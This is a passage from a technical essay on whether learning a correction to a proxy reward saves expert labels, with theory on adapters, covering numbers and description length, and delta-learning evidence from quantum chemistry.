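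The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as the reversed proxy shows. Suppose there are two replies, one polite and one blunt, and the starting model picks each half the time. The proxy's policy picks the polite reply with probability 90% for some questions and 60% for others. If the true reward is the exact reverse, the expert picks the polite reply with probability 10% and 40% for those questions. The proxy never produces these distributions, so image inclusion fails, even though changing the sign of the proxy reward would fully correct it.

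Zhu and colleagues also suggest using the conditions to decide how to collect feedback. A hospital that wants cheap labels should prefer medical students to untrained crowd workers, even if both are wrong equally often, because the students' wrong answers are more likely to preserve the distinctions that matter.

### Encoder, adapter and decoder

Under these conditions, Zhu and colleagues prove that the proxy's policy splits into three parts:

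$$\pi_p=\varphi\circ\Theta\circ\tau$$

The encoder τ turns a question into D + 1 non-negative weights that add up to 1. The linear map Θ uses these weights to mix D + 1 fixed points, which gives a location in a D-dimensional space. The decoder φ turns the location into a distribution over answers. The expert's policy then uses the same three parts with one addition, the adapter ψ:

$$\pi_r=\varphi\circ\Theta\circ\psi\circ\tau$$

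In the medical example, the encoder places both headache patients at the same location. Because the doctors share level sets, that location determines what the expert would do, which is order a blood test. Image inclusion means that the student gives the same advice to patients at some other location. The adapter moves the headache patients there, and the student's decoder then produces the expert's advice. The Lipschitz condition ensures that the adapter sends nearby locations to nearby locations.

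Training has two stages. In stage 1, the developer fits the encoder, linear map and decoder to the plentiful comparisons from the proxy. The method is direct preference optimisation, which puts the reward implied by a policy into the Bradley-Terry likelihood and trains the policy directly, with no separate reward model. In stage 2, the developer freezes those parts, inserts the adapter, and fits only the adapter to the n expert comparisons by maximising

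$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\psi(y_i^{+}\mid q_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^{+}\mid q_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\psi(y_i^{-}\mid q_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^{-}\mid q_i)}\right)$$

where y⁺ is the answer the expert preferred, y⁻ is the other one, and π_ψ is the policy with adapter ψ. Unlike the likelihood for an additive correction, this one has no offset, so a proxy that is confidently wrong doesn't pull the estimate towards its own scores.

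### What the label bounds establish

An adapter that can't change quickly is roughly determined by its values on a fine grid. A grid with spacing 0.1 has about 10 points in one dimension and 10ᴰ in D dimensions. Each grid point adds unknown numbers, so the number of labels that suffice grows roughly in proportion to the number of grid points. Leaving out a logarithmic factor and the dependence on the confidence level, the bound that Zhu and colleagues prove for the adapter is of order

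$$\frac{D}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{96\,L\sqrt D}{\varepsilon}\right)^{D}$$

L now combines the Lipschitz constants of the decoder, linear map and adapter. The target ε is the largest gap, over all policies in the class, between the average loss on the labelled comparisons and the expected loss on new ones. Without the proxy, the bound has nearly the same form, but with D replaced by D′, the dimension of a general-purpose embedding of the question (a list of numbers that a large pretrained model computes from the text). The paper assumes that D′ is much larger than D.

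With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the expression is 96,000 for D = 1 and about 370 million for D = 2. The bound without the proxy exceeds 10³⁴ for D′ = 10. Even 96,000 labels are more than most developers could pay for, so the theorem is useful mainly for showing how the number of labels grows with the dimension, not for planning a budget.

Both bounds give a sufficient number of labels. The theorems use the symbol Ω, which usually marks a lower bound, but the proofs don't show that any learner needs that many. Comparing the two bounds therefore doesn't prove that the proxy saves labels, since a learner without it might need far fewer than its bound. Yao and colleagues prove a stronger kind of result for sparse rewards, with upper and lower bounds that match up to constants.

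A matching lower bound probably exists here too. Even if D = 1 and the adapter changes nothing, the encoder could be any sufficiently smooth function of the D′ numbers in the embedding. A learner without the proxy would have to learn that function from expert labels, and the standard worst-case lower bound for smooth functions has D′ in the exponent. Zhu and colleagues don't prove this in the preprint, and the published abstract doesn't mention a lower bound.

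The comparison also leaves out a common alternative. A developer without a proxy can train a linear reward on a pretrained model's features, as Yao and colleagues did with the 2,048 numbers in the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B. By their rate of d/n, the number of labels needed then grows in proportion to the number of features, not exponentially. If the proxy's representation had only 10 numbers and a linear map from them were enough, reusing it would reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of about 200, assuming similar constants. That reduction is still large, but it depends on the proxy's representation being much more compact than the pretrained model's.

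The analysis also assumes that stage 1 recovers the encoder, linear map and decoder perfectly. In practice the encoder will misplace some questions, and expert labels generally can't correct this while the encoder is frozen. If it misplaces a question by η, the final policy's log-probabilities, multiplied by β, can be off by up to Lη. Learning the encoder is the hard part of the problem. Fitting it from a ten-dimensional embedding would take more than 10³⁴ proxy comparisons by the same kind of bound, which is more than anyone could collect. The assumption is more plausible if the proxy is already a good network for a closely related task.

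The preprint has no experiments, only a promise of some, and the published abstract doesn't mention any. The slides add a small constructed example. Each question is a list of five random numbers with three possible answers, and the expert's policy depends on the question only through a single number, so D = 1. Zhu and colleagues get the proxy by dividing the logarithms of the expert's probabilities by 5 and rescaling so that the new probabilities add up to 1. This turns 90%, 9% and 1% into about 49%, 31% and 20%. The example satisfies their conditions but is very easy. If the starting model treats all answers equally, the true reward is just five times the proxy reward, plus an amount that depends only on the question. The proxy already ranks the answers correctly, and a learner that takes p as an input has only one number to find. The example therefore doesn't test whether internal features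 are more useful than the output.

### Inputs that share a representation

The main objection to the adapter, from those who prefer an additive correction, is that it must give the same result for any two inputs with the same representation, however many labels it is trained on. A residual that takes the raw input can separate them.

In the earlier help-desk example, answers A and B share a proxy score, as do C and D, so the best map from that score gives each pair its average true reward, 3.5 for A and B and 2.5 for C and D. Every answer is then off by 1.5, so the mean squared error is 2.25, compared with 3.5 for the uncorrected proxy. The two-term residual given earlier leaves no error. The rule's internal features might not help, because a greeting check, a word count and an overlap score can easily be the same for a true promise of a refund and a false one.

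In general, the mean squared error of any adapter is at least

$$F=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(r\mid\tau(x))\big]$$

which is the average variance of the true reward among inputs that share a representation. (For a reward model, τ(x) stands for the features of the question and answer together.) The adapter's learning curve falls quickly at first and then levels off at F, while the residual's curve falls more slowly but can go lower.

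Suppose a linear adapter has 10 weights, a linear residual on raw features has 1,000, and the labels have noise of variance 1. Their squared errors after n labels are roughly F + 10/n and 1,000/n. If F = 0.25, the adapter is better up to about 4,000 labels and the residual is better after that. If the residual is sparse, with ten wrong weights out of a thousand, its error is about 46/n by the rate from Yao and colleagues, again leaving out constants, and it becomes more accurate than the adapter after about 150 labels.

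Neural networks rarely give two different texts exactly the same representation, so near-collisions are the more common problem. If two answers are 0.01 apart in the representation and their true rewards differ by 1, the adapter needs a Lipschitz constant L of at least 100. In the bound above, raising L from 1 to 100 multiplies the number of labels by 100ᴰ, or 10,000 for D = 2. Nearly erasing a distinction during the proxy's training can therefore be almost as bad as losing it entirely. This is a risk because stage 1 trains the encoder only to predict the proxy's choices, so the encoder can discard information that only the expert uses.

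A developer can reduce F by attaching the adapter to an earlier layer. In an ordinary feedforward network, each layer computes its values from the one before, so an earlier layer keeps every distinction that a later one makes. But an earlier layer often has more dimensions and includes details that don't affect the reward, so the adapter needs more labels. An adapter attached to the raw input uses nothing from the proxy and has to learn the full reward. Fine-tuning the encoder can also restore lost distinctions, but it requires fitting many more parameters.

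Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start from hand-written reward functions, which may have few internal features worth reusing. When the proxy is a trained network, a developer can estimate F before choosing whether to reuse its internal features or add to its output. The developer finds pairs of answers with nearly identical representations, asks the expert to score both, and averages half the squared difference. The developer then estimates the variance of the expert's noise from repeated scores of the same answer, and subtracts it from the average to get F. With 50 pairs and roughly normal differences, the average has a standard error of about 20% of its value. An estimate of F close to zero favours the adapter, while a large one means that some expert labels have to go towards learning distinctions that the proxy doesn't make.

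## The case that the correction is as hard to learn as the reward

Every saving so far depends on an assumption about how the proxy relates to the true reward: that only a few weights are wrong, that the difference between the two is smooth, or that they share a representation. A sceptic can reply that developers rarely know whether any such assumption holds. Without one, learning the correction takes exactly as many labels as learning the full reward in the worst case, and with some ordinary proxies it takes more.

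### Subtracting a known function

Let F be the class of functions that the true reward might be, and fix a proxy p. The residual then belongs to the class F − p, which contains f − p for every f in F. For any two functions in F,

$$\big\|(f-p)-(f'-p)\big\|=\|f-f'\|$$

Subtracting the proxy p from every reward function in F leaves the distances between the functions unchanged. If a set of functions covers F to some accuracy, subtracting p from each of them gives a set that covers F − p to the same accuracy, so the two classes have the same covering number.

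In the earlier example, five values covered an unknown weight between 0 and 1. If the proxy's weight is 0.37, its error lies between −0.37 and 0.63, and covering that range again takes five values (−0.27, −0.07, 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53). However good the proxy is, ten weights still give 5¹⁰ combinations, for which 990 labels suffice.

Those are only sufficient numbers of labels, but the equality also holds for the number a learner must have. Any method for learning r becomes a method for learning g if the developer subtracts p from its output. Any method for learning g becomes a method for learning r if the developer subtracts p from the labels first and adds it back at the end. The errors match exactly, so for any number of labels

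$$\inf_{\hat g}\ \sup_{r\in F}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g-(r-p)\|^2\;=\;\inf_{\hat r}\ \sup_{r\in F}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat r-r\|^2$$

where the infimum picks the best method and the supremum picks the hardest reward. The same holds for comparisons, because the developer can compute p(a) − p(b) for every pair.

This argument's only premise is that every reward in F is still possible after the developer has seen p. Bastani assumes that the error is sparse, which rules out nearly all of F. The remaining class is small whether we describe it by its rewards or by its residuals.

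### How strong the link has to be

Even unlimited proxy data can be worth only a limited number of expert labels. Chen and Feng (2026), in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, study yes/no labels where the boundary between good and bad cases may point in a different direction for the proxy than for the expert. Let s be the strength of the proxy's signal along the expert's direction and τ the largest possible size of the rest. Up to constants, m proxy observations are then worth

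$$\frac{m s^2}{1+m\tau^2}$$

expert labels. With s = 0.5 and τ = 0.05, ten thousand observations are worth about 96 labels, and no number of observations is worth more than 100. More proxy data pin down the proxy's direction, but not how far or which way it is tilted from the expert's. If s is zero, the proxy data are worth nothing.

Knowing that the error is small may not be enough either. Qu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that has data from one environment and must find a good policy in another, where actions have slightly different consequences. Suppose a task lasts ten steps and the learner wants a total reward within 0.01 of the best possible. Their lower bound implies that, in the worst case, the old data reduce the number of new samples needed by at most a constant factor, even if the learner knows that no action's outcome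 probabilities have shifted by more than 0.0048 (in total variation distance).

Qu and colleagues call this bound conservative. They show that their algorithm needs fewer samples in many cases if the learner knows that the outcome probabilities for each action either stayed exactly the same or changed by at least a known amount. The learner can then find where the two environments differ and reuse the old data everywhere else, much as Bastani's method reuses the correct weights.

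A known limit on the error can also be enough when the developer only has to find the best of a few options. *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (2026) gives a condition for this. Suppose the help desk's best reply template truly earns 4, and old data give another template an average of 2. If the old averages are off by at most 1, the second template earns at most 3 and can't be the best. If they might be off by 3, it could earn 5, and the old data don't help rule it out. With no known limit on the error, no method can improve on the standard lower bound for learning without old data.

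The usual reply to these arguments is that worst cases need not be typical, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' own work supports it. Their theorems bound the regret, which is the total reward lost while learning. The bounds depend on the number of features and the size of the true reward's weights, but not on the quality of the proxy, and they are slightly looser than the bounds for learning from scratch. In most of their simulated tasks, however, repairing a proxy took fewer preferences than learning from scratch. They ran a version of the method without an exploration step that the bounds rely on, so the theory doesn't strictly cover it. A proxy can therefore save labels even when the worst-case bound shows no saving, though the developer still has to check whether a particular proxy does.

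### The shortest description of the error

Covering numbers describe whole classes, but a developer may care about only one reward and one proxy, and for that pair g may be simpler than r.

Kolmogorov complexity defines "simpler" for single objects. The complexity K(x) of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008, *Algorithmic Information Theory*). A string of 10,000 ones has a very short program, but a string of 10,000 coin flips almost certainly doesn't, because fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. For a function, the program must compute its value at any input to any requested precision. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant. No program can calculate K in general, so it is useful for arguments rather than for measurement.

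We also need the conditional complexity K(x|y), which is the length of the shortest program for x when y is available for free. Suppose the learner has p. A program for g becomes a program for r with one more instruction, "add p(x)", and a program for r becomes a program for g with the instruction "subtract p(x)". So

$$\big|K(r\mid p)-K(g\mid p)\big|\le c$$

where c is roughly the length of that instruction, whatever r and p are.

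A learner that prefers short programs needs more labels the longer the program it ends up with, under a bound used in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023). For errors between 0 and 1, about 35 labels per bit of program are enough to keep the true error within 0.1 of the training error with 95% confidence. A function of 1,000 bits takes about 34,800 labels, and an extra instruction of ten bits adds about 350. By this measure, g and r are almost equally hard to learn.

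The argument is correct, but it assumes that the learner has p in both cases. A developer who ignores the proxy has to learn a function of complexity K(r), which can be much larger than K(r|p). The help desk's true reward might take thousands of bits to write out, but given the company's rule it takes only two more terms. The difference between K(r) and K(r|p) is, to a close approximation, what Grünwald and Vitányi call the mutual information between r and p, and it can't be negative by more than a constant. The argument therefore shows that a learner with access to p(x) can get the same benefit by fitting r directly as by fitting g, not that the proxy is useless.

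Goldblum and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that worst cases are typical. A "no free lunch" theorem states that all learners do equally well on unseen cases, averaged over every possible way of labelling them. A correction is no easier to learn than the full reward under this average, because if every labelling is equally likely, so is every pattern of proxy errors. But almost all of those labellings are random noise with no short description. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real tabular and image datasets, and most shrank far below the size that random labels would need.

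This is a good answer to anyone who treats all rewards as equally likely, but it gives little support to learning the correction instead of the full reward. If real rewards have short descriptions, they also take fewer labels to learn without a proxy. The compression results are about labels, not the difference between an expert's labels and a proxy's, so they don't show whether the labels or the difference is simpler.

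### A proxy that gets only the easy part right

Suppose an expert's score for a written mathematical proof is the sum of a fluency score and a correctness score. The proxy measures fluency perfectly and ignores correctness, so the residual is the entire correctness score.

Suppose fluency depends on 10 unknown weights and correctness on 1,000, and the proxy already scores fluency perfectly. By the simplified count used earlier, about 81,500 labels suffice to learn all 1,010 weights, and about 80,700 suffice to learn the 1,000 for correctness. The proxy is perfect on half of the scoring criteria but reduces the number of labels by only about 1%.

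The counts add up this way because a label that helps with one unknown may carry no information about the others. *Help Me Help You* (2024) proves a lower bound using a problem with d kinds of input, where each kind has its own unknown value and each label concerns only one kind. With n labels of noise variance σ², no method can guarantee an error below order dσ²/n unless there is enough useful data from a related task. A proxy that determines 10 of 1,010 unknowns therefore reduces the number of labels needed by about 1%.

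The correction can be as hard to learn as the reward even when designers build the proxy to resemble the reward. A fluency score resembles the expert's score and may even account for most of the variation in it. Such proxies are probably common, since leaving out the part that needs expertise is often what makes a score easy to compute, as with the help desk's word counts. The difficulty may also be concentrated in what the proxy leaves out. The hard-core lemma, a result in complexity theory, makes this possibility precise.

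But a part of the reward that takes little compute to evaluate can still take many labels to learn. A formal proof checker needs little compute, while learning to judge correctness from an expert's scores could take an enormous number of labels. If the company's proxy were such a checker, only the 10 fluency weights would remain to be learned, and 990 labels would suffice. The advantage of learning only the correction depends on how many labels the proxy's part would have taken to learn, and how often the proxy agrees with the expert is a poor measure of that.

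An experiment by Du and colleagues comes fairly close to this situation. They used two robotics datasets with eight inputs, one nearly linear with little noise and the other non-linear and noisy. A model of the first dataset served as the proxy for the second. These are the mean squared errors with kernel ridge regression, where the correction method could also rescale the proxy:

| Labels from the second dataset | Learning from scratch | Learning a correction |
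|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.080 | 0.146 |
| 20 | 0.078 | 0.066 |
| 40 | 0.063 | 0.053 |
| 80 | 0.050 | 0.048 |
| 160 | 0.048 | 0.043 |
| 320 | 0.040 | 0.041 |

With 80 labels, the correction was as accurate as learning from scratch with 160, a much larger saving than 1%. It had no advantage by 320 labels, and with 10 it did much worse than learning from scratch. Most of the differences are no larger than the reported standard deviations, so the exact saving is uncertain. Still, a proxy that misses the non-linear part of a problem can evidently help when labels are scarce.

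### A simple reward with a jagged proxy

Suppose the true reward is simple and the proxy is a large neural network with many small quirks. The residual then has to contain the reward and also cancel every quirk.

For example, the expert gives three nearly identical refund replies a score of 4, and the network gives them 4.6, 3.1 and 4.3. After seeing the first two labels, a learner without the proxy correctly predicts 4 for the third reply. A learner that averages nearby residuals, here −0.6 and +0.9, adds 0.15 to the network's 4.3 and predicts 4.45. If the quirks have a variance of 0.25 and change too quickly for the correction to follow, the corrected proxy's mean squared error can't fall below about 0.25, however many labels the developer collects.

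By the smoothness rates given earlier, a residual that has to follow the proxy's quirks can need many more labels than the reward. In two dimensions, if the reward has smoothness close to 1 and the proxy has smoothness 1/2, the residual also has smoothness 1/2. Ignoring constants, reaching a squared error of 0.01 then takes 10,000 labels for the reward and a million for the residual. In the case for corrections, these two label counts were reversed.

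Description length gives a general version. Since p = r − g, a program for r and a program for g together yield p, so

$$K(g)\ \ge\ K(p)-K(r)-c$$

If the reward takes 500 bits to describe and the network can't be compressed below a million, the residual on its own takes nearly a million bits. At 35 labels per bit, the bound is about 17,500 labels for learning the reward and 35 million for learning the residual.

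The extra difficulty disappears if the learner can use p(x) as an input. It can then express the residual as "the simple reward minus p(x)", which is hardly longer than the reward itself. The learner still has to find the simple reward, though, so this doesn't save any labels.

### A proxy that has nothing to do with the reward

Suppose that only 10 of 1,000 features affect the reward and that an unrelated proxy has an arbitrary weight on every feature. The residual then has 1,000 nonzero weights. The rates from Yao and colleagues give 46 units of labels for learning the reward and 1,000 for learning the residual.

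Few developers would use such a proxy deliberately, so the reply that proxies resemble the reward works best here. But a proxy doesn't have to be entirely unrelated to be useless. Li, Cai and Li (2020), in *Transfer Learning for High-dimensional Linear Regression*, prove upper and lower bounds that match up to constants. The reward has k nonzero weights out of d, and h limits the sum of the absolute differences between its weights and the proxy's. With plenty of proxy data and n expert labels, the best possible squared error in the weights is of order

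$$\min\left\{\frac{k\log d}{n},\ \ h\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{n}},\ \ h^2\right\}$$

The first term is the error from using the expert labels alone. For 10 nonzero weights out of 1,000 and 690 labels, it is about 0.1. A proxy with h = 0.2 reduces the error to 0.02, and one with h = 0.5 to 0.05. When h is 1 or more, the proxy does not improve the rate. To explain the lower bound, Li and colleagues point to the case where all the proxy's weights are zero, so the residual is the reward itself. *Fixed-Gaussian Spectral Algorithms* (2025) uses a similar case in its lower bound for smooth functions.

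Well beyond this threshold, correcting the proxy with Li and colleagues' two-step method at best matches fitting the ordinary LASSO to the expert labels, and it can do worse, according to *Residual Importance Weighted Transfer Learning For High-dimensional Linear Regression* (2023).

### Noise in the experts' labels

Experts are inconsistent, and subtracting the proxy from their labels doesn't remove their errors. If a label is y = r(x) + e, where e is the expert's random error, then y − p(x) = g(x) + e. When e has variance 1, estimating a correction that is the same for every answer to within a squared error of 0.01 takes 100 labels, and estimating one with ten unknown weights takes about 1,000. With comparisons, an expert who follows the Bradley-Terry model picks the worse of two answers 27% of the time when their rewards differ by 1, and including the proxy as an offset doesn't change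 that rate.

Noise therefore sets a minimum number of labels for any correction, but it isn't a reason to prefer learning the full reward. In linear regression, it multiplies both label counts by the same factor. At a target squared error of 0.1 and noise of variance 1, a reward with 1,000 unknown weights takes about 10,000 labels, and a correction to ten known features takes 100. At variance 4, the counts are 40,000 and 400, so the correction saves more labels. *When to Transfer* (2025) similarly finds that, for linear models with a very large source dataset, noisier target labels increase the gain from transfer and larger differences between the tasks reduce it.

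### Dropping the proxy or choosing a better one

A developer doesn't have to decide in advance whether the proxy is useful. Du and colleagues include "ignore the proxy" among the options that a learner compares on held-out labels, and they prove that the resulting error is at most of the same order as the error from learning from scratch. Li and colleagues get similar protection by always including the estimate from expert labels alone among the candidates. In Chen and Feng's work, protecting against an arbitrary proxy increases the error by at most a logarithmic factor.

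This convincingly answers the objection that a jagged or unrelated proxy does harm, but not the claim that the correction saves no labels, since a developer who drops the proxy still has to learn the full reward. It also doesn't help the company with the fluency score, whose proxy is worth keeping but saves only 1% of the labels.

Choosing a proxy that resembles the reward is more promising, because the resemblance can rule out some rewards in F, whereas the argument assumes that all of them remain possible. How much this helps depends on the kind of resemblance. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy by its correlation with the true reward. It proves that, however low the correlation, there is some environment where a policy trained on the proxy, with a penalty for straying from a base policy, is optimal under the true reward. The developer needs no correction in such an environment,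 but the result shows only that such an environment exists.

For learning the reward itself, correlation rules out surprisingly little. Take 1,000 uncorrelated features of equal variance, and scale the proxy and the reward to have variance 1. If their correlation is 0.9, the reward's weights are

$$\beta = 0.9\,a+0.44\,u$$

where a holds the proxy's weights and u is a vector of length 1 at right angles to a. The correlation fixes the two coefficients, but u can still point anywhere in the remaining 999 dimensions. A proxy with ten wrong weights and a proxy with a thousand slightly wrong weights can have the same correlation with the reward, although the first takes far fewer labels to correct. The unknown part does account for only 19% of the reward's variance, so the developer has less error to remove, but just as many directions in which to look for it.

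## Is a small error an easy one to learn? Evidence from chemistry

A close proxy saves many labels if small errors tend to be simple, but if an error's size is unrelated to its simplicity, a developer with a close proxy may need nearly as many labels as one with no proxy. Chemists have a lot of evidence on this question, because they routinely use a few slow, accurate calculations to correct many fast, less accurate ones.

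### How large the residual is

A learner that knows only a function's average has a mean squared error equal to the function's variance, so the variance is roughly where the learning curve starts. Write s_r and s_p for the standard deviations of the reward and the proxy, and ρ for their correlation. Since g = r − p,

$$\mathrm{Var}(g)=s_r^2+s_p^2-2\rho\,s_r s_p$$

The difference between the reward and the proxy has a smaller variance than the reward itself only if ρ > s_p/(2s_r), where ρ is the correlation between the two and s_p and s_r are the standard deviations of the proxy and the reward. If the proxy and the reward vary equally, the correlation has to exceed 0.5. Below the threshold, subtracting the proxy leaves the learner more variance to explain than ignoring it would.

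Multiplying the proxy by a constant b first avoids this problem. The variance of r − bp is lowest at b = ρs_r/s_p, where it equals (1 − ρ²)s_r², which is never more than the variance of the reward. With equal variances, the share of the reward's variance left to learn is:

| Correlation | Proxy subtracted as it is | Proxy scaled first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.91 |

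The help desk's rule fails this test. Over the four answers in the first example, its correlation with the expert is 0.32, below the threshold of 0.47, so the residual has a variance of 3.25, compared with 2.5 for the reward. The residual is still easy to learn, because two terms describe it exactly. Scaling the rule by the best factor, one third, reduces the variance to 2.25 and removes a term, leaving r − p/3 = 10/3 − 3 × (wrong).

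Scaling can also make a correction harder to learn. Suppose the proxy has the right weights for 990 of 1,000 features, its correlation with the true reward is 0.9, and the two have equal variance. The best scaling factor is 0.9, which reduces the variance left to learn from 0.20 to 0.19 but makes nearly all of the 990 correct weights wrong. Under the rates from Yao and colleagues, the number of labels needed rises from 46 units to about 1,000.

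### Offset and slope

Over a wide range of label counts, many learning curves roughly follow

$$\text{error}=a\,n^{-b}$$

On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with offset log a and slope −b. Reaching an error of e takes (a/e)^(1/b) labels. Halving a divides the number of labels by 2^(1/b) for any target error, which is a factor of 4 when b = 1/2 and 16 when b = 1/4. The saving from a larger b grows as the target error shrinks. With a = 1, raising b from 1/4 to 1/2 reduces the labels needed from 10,000 to 100 for an error of 0.1, and from 160,000 to 400 for an error of 0.05. In the theory above, a sparse error in the proxy lowers a, while a smooth one raises b.

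If the labels have no noise, a small residual lowers *a* even when it is as complex as the reward. Kernel ridge regression predicts with weighted sums of the labels, and the weights don't depend on the labels' values, so halving every label halves every prediction and every error. A residual that is half the reward everywhere therefore has the same slope and half the *a*, and takes 4 or 16 times fewer labels to learn.

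*Ab initio machine learning in chemical compound space* (Huang and von Lilienfeld, 2021) reports that the slope is usually about the same for every complete way of describing a molecule to the learner, and that it relates to the effective number of dimensions of the problem. The offset depends on how well the description captures the relevant physics. No general theory predicts either number (*AI4X Roadmap*, 2025), so researchers mostly have to measure them.

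### A bound that combines size and smoothness

Lin and Reimherr (2024), in *Smoothness Adaptive Hypothesis Transfer Learning*, add the size of the residual to the kind of bound that Du and colleagues proved. They assume that the reward and the proxy both have smoothness α_r and that the residual has smoothness α_g, which is at least as high. With m proxy observations and n expert labels, the best possible squared error is, up to logarithms, of order

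$$m^{-\frac{2\alpha_r}{2\alpha_r+d}}+\xi\,n^{-\frac{2\alpha_g}{2\alpha_g+d}},\qquad \xi=\frac{h^2}{\|p\|^2}$$

Here h is an upper limit on the size of the residual, and ‖p‖ is the size of the proxy. The factor ξ measures the strength of the residual relative to the proxy, and Lin and Reimherr interpret it as controlling the angle between the proxy and the reward.

These sizes depend on how steeply a function changes as well as on its values, so a residual with low variance can still have a large h. For example, a ripple of height 0.1 is as steep as a wave of height 10 if it oscillates a hundred times as fast. The numerator of ξ is also more informative than the denominator. If the company added the same large, known function to both the rule and the expert's scores, ξ would fall, but the residual would stay the same and take just as many labels to learn.

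When the proxy is a poor match, ξ is large and the second term dominates. Lin and Reimherr point out that the error is still no worse than that of learning from the expert labels alone, up to a constant factor, because the difference between two functions of smoothness α_r is at least that smooth, so the exponent can't get worse. However, a constant factor in the error can mean a large factor in labels. If the squared error falls as n^(−1/2), offsetting a threefold increase in squared error takes nine times as many labels. The guarantee also doesn't cover the jagged network discussed earlier, because it assumes that the proxy is as smooth as the reward. Lin and Reimherr leave rougher proxies to future work.

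An earlier paper by the same researchers, *On Hypothesis Transfer Learning of Functional Linear Models* (2022), found the same factor when each input is a whole curve. In its simulations, transfer sometimes did worse than learning from the 150 target observations alone when the source datasets were few and very different from the target.

### Correcting cheap calculations of molecular energy

In principle, chemists can calculate a molecule's energy from the Schrödinger equation, but accurate approximations take a lot of computing time. *Big Data meets Quantum Chemistry Approximations* (Ramakrishnan, Rupp and colleagues, 2015) introduced delta-learning, in which a model learns the difference between the results of a fast calculation and an accurate one. The fast calculation, called the baseline, is the proxy, and each run of the accurate method provides one label.

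Their main test used 6,095 molecules, all made of the same atoms (C₇H₁₀O₂) connected in different ways. The target was the heat needed to break each molecule into separate atoms, calculated with G4MP2, a method about as accurate as experiments. They compared three baselines. PM7 is a very fast method that replaces much of the physics with fitted parameters. PBE and B3LYP are slower and belong to density functional theory (DFT), which works from the density of the electrons. For each baseline, kernel ridge regression learned the residual from N random molecules, using the charges of the atoms and the distances between them. The mean absolute errors on the remaining molecules, in kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), were:

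| Labels | PM7 | PBE | B3LYP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 2,000 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5,000 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

B3LYP's error was both smaller than PM7's and easier to learn. Chemists usually aim for an error of 1 kcal/mol, which both DFT baselines reached within 1,000 labels and PM7 did not reach with 5,000. B3LYP was more accurate with 100 labels than PM7 was with 5,000, so PM7 would need more than fifty times as many labels to match it, even though PM7's initial error was only 2.6 times as large. The first 1,000 labels removed 72% of B3LYP's error but only 39% of PM7's.

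In a closely related test on the same molecules, every corrected baseline did better than a model trained without a baseline. Ramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that the learning curves have similar slopes and differ mainly in their offsets. The table supports this only roughly. Between 1,000 and 5,000 labels, the slope b is about 0.5 for PM7 and 0.35 for B3LYP, though rounding makes the second figure uncertain.

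A harder test used QM9, a collection of about 134,000 small organic molecules. This time the target was B3LYP itself, and PM7 was the baseline. Ramakrishnan and von Lilienfeld (2015), in *Machine Learning, Quantum Mechanics, and Chemical Compound Space*, give the errors:

| Method | Labels | Mean absolute error (kcal/mol) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 1,000 | 13.5 |
| PM7 alone | 0 | 7.2 |
| PM7 with a learned correction | 1,000 | 4.8 |
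| PM7 with a learned correction | 10,000 | 3.0 |

PM7 with no labels at all was nearly twice as accurate as direct learning with 1,000. Most of the improvement from 13.5 to 4.8 kcal/mol therefore came from the baseline, not from learning its error. The error was slow to learn, since ten times as many labels reduced the remaining error from 4.8 to 3.0, which makes b about 0.2. If the curve continued at that slope, reaching 1 kcal/mol would take about two million labels, far more than there are molecules in the collection. Rare large errors were even slower to learn. PM7 was wrong by 86.0 kcal/mol on its worst molecule, and the correction was still wrong by 58.0 after 10,000 labels.

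### Smaller errors that were no easier to learn

Ramakrishnan and colleagues also tried improving PM7 before correcting it, by refitting all of its parameters to accurate results for up to 128 molecules. The correction then started from a smaller error, but its advantage over correcting ordinary PM7 disappeared beyond about 1,000 training molecules. A second fast method, OM2, gave a similar result.

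The likely reason is that refitting removed the part of the error that was easiest to learn. PM7 has a fixed formula, so changing its parameters can remove only errors that the formula can express. A flexible correction learns those errors anyway once it has enough labels, and the same difficult errors then remain with either version of the baseline. Similarly, a developer who tunes a proxy's weights on a small set of expert scores might make the proxy much more accurate but save few labels when learning the correction.

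In another experiment, the larger error was easier to learn. The target was the energy of a molecule's outermost electrons, and the baselines were ZINDO, a fast method with fitted parameters, and PBE0, a DFT method. ZINDO was initially off by 0.78 electronvolts on average and PBE0 by more than 2. After 1,000 labels, the error was 0.23 with ZINDO and less than 0.1 with PBE0. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest that the errors of more sophisticated methods vary more smoothly from molecule to molecule. Part of PBE0's error may also have been a constant shift, which counts fully towards the average absolute error but takes only a few labels to remove. A constant shift doesn't affect variance, so variance is a somewhat better guide than average error, but a smooth residual and an intricate one can have the same variance.

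Krug, Khan and von Lilienfeld (2024), in *Alchemical harmonic approximation based potential for iso-electronic diatomics*, found a similar contrast in two-atom molecules. They derived a formula for the energies of a family of molecules with the same number of electrons, calibrated on a single accurate calculation. Using this formula as a baseline reduced the labels needed for chemical accuracy from about 1,000 to about 100. They then replaced part of the formula with the Morse potential, a standard curve for the energy of a chemical bond. This second baseline hardly helped, and sometimes did worse than learning the energies directly, although the two formulas are about equally accurate when fitted to a single molecule.

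Even with the good baseline, the tenfold saving applied only to molecules like those in the training data. When predicting the energy of carbon monoxide, which was not in the training data, direct learning had an error of about 0.1 hartree (63 kcal/mol), while the baseline with its learned correction was off by about 3 hartree, according to the corrected version of the paper.

### When the advantage lasts

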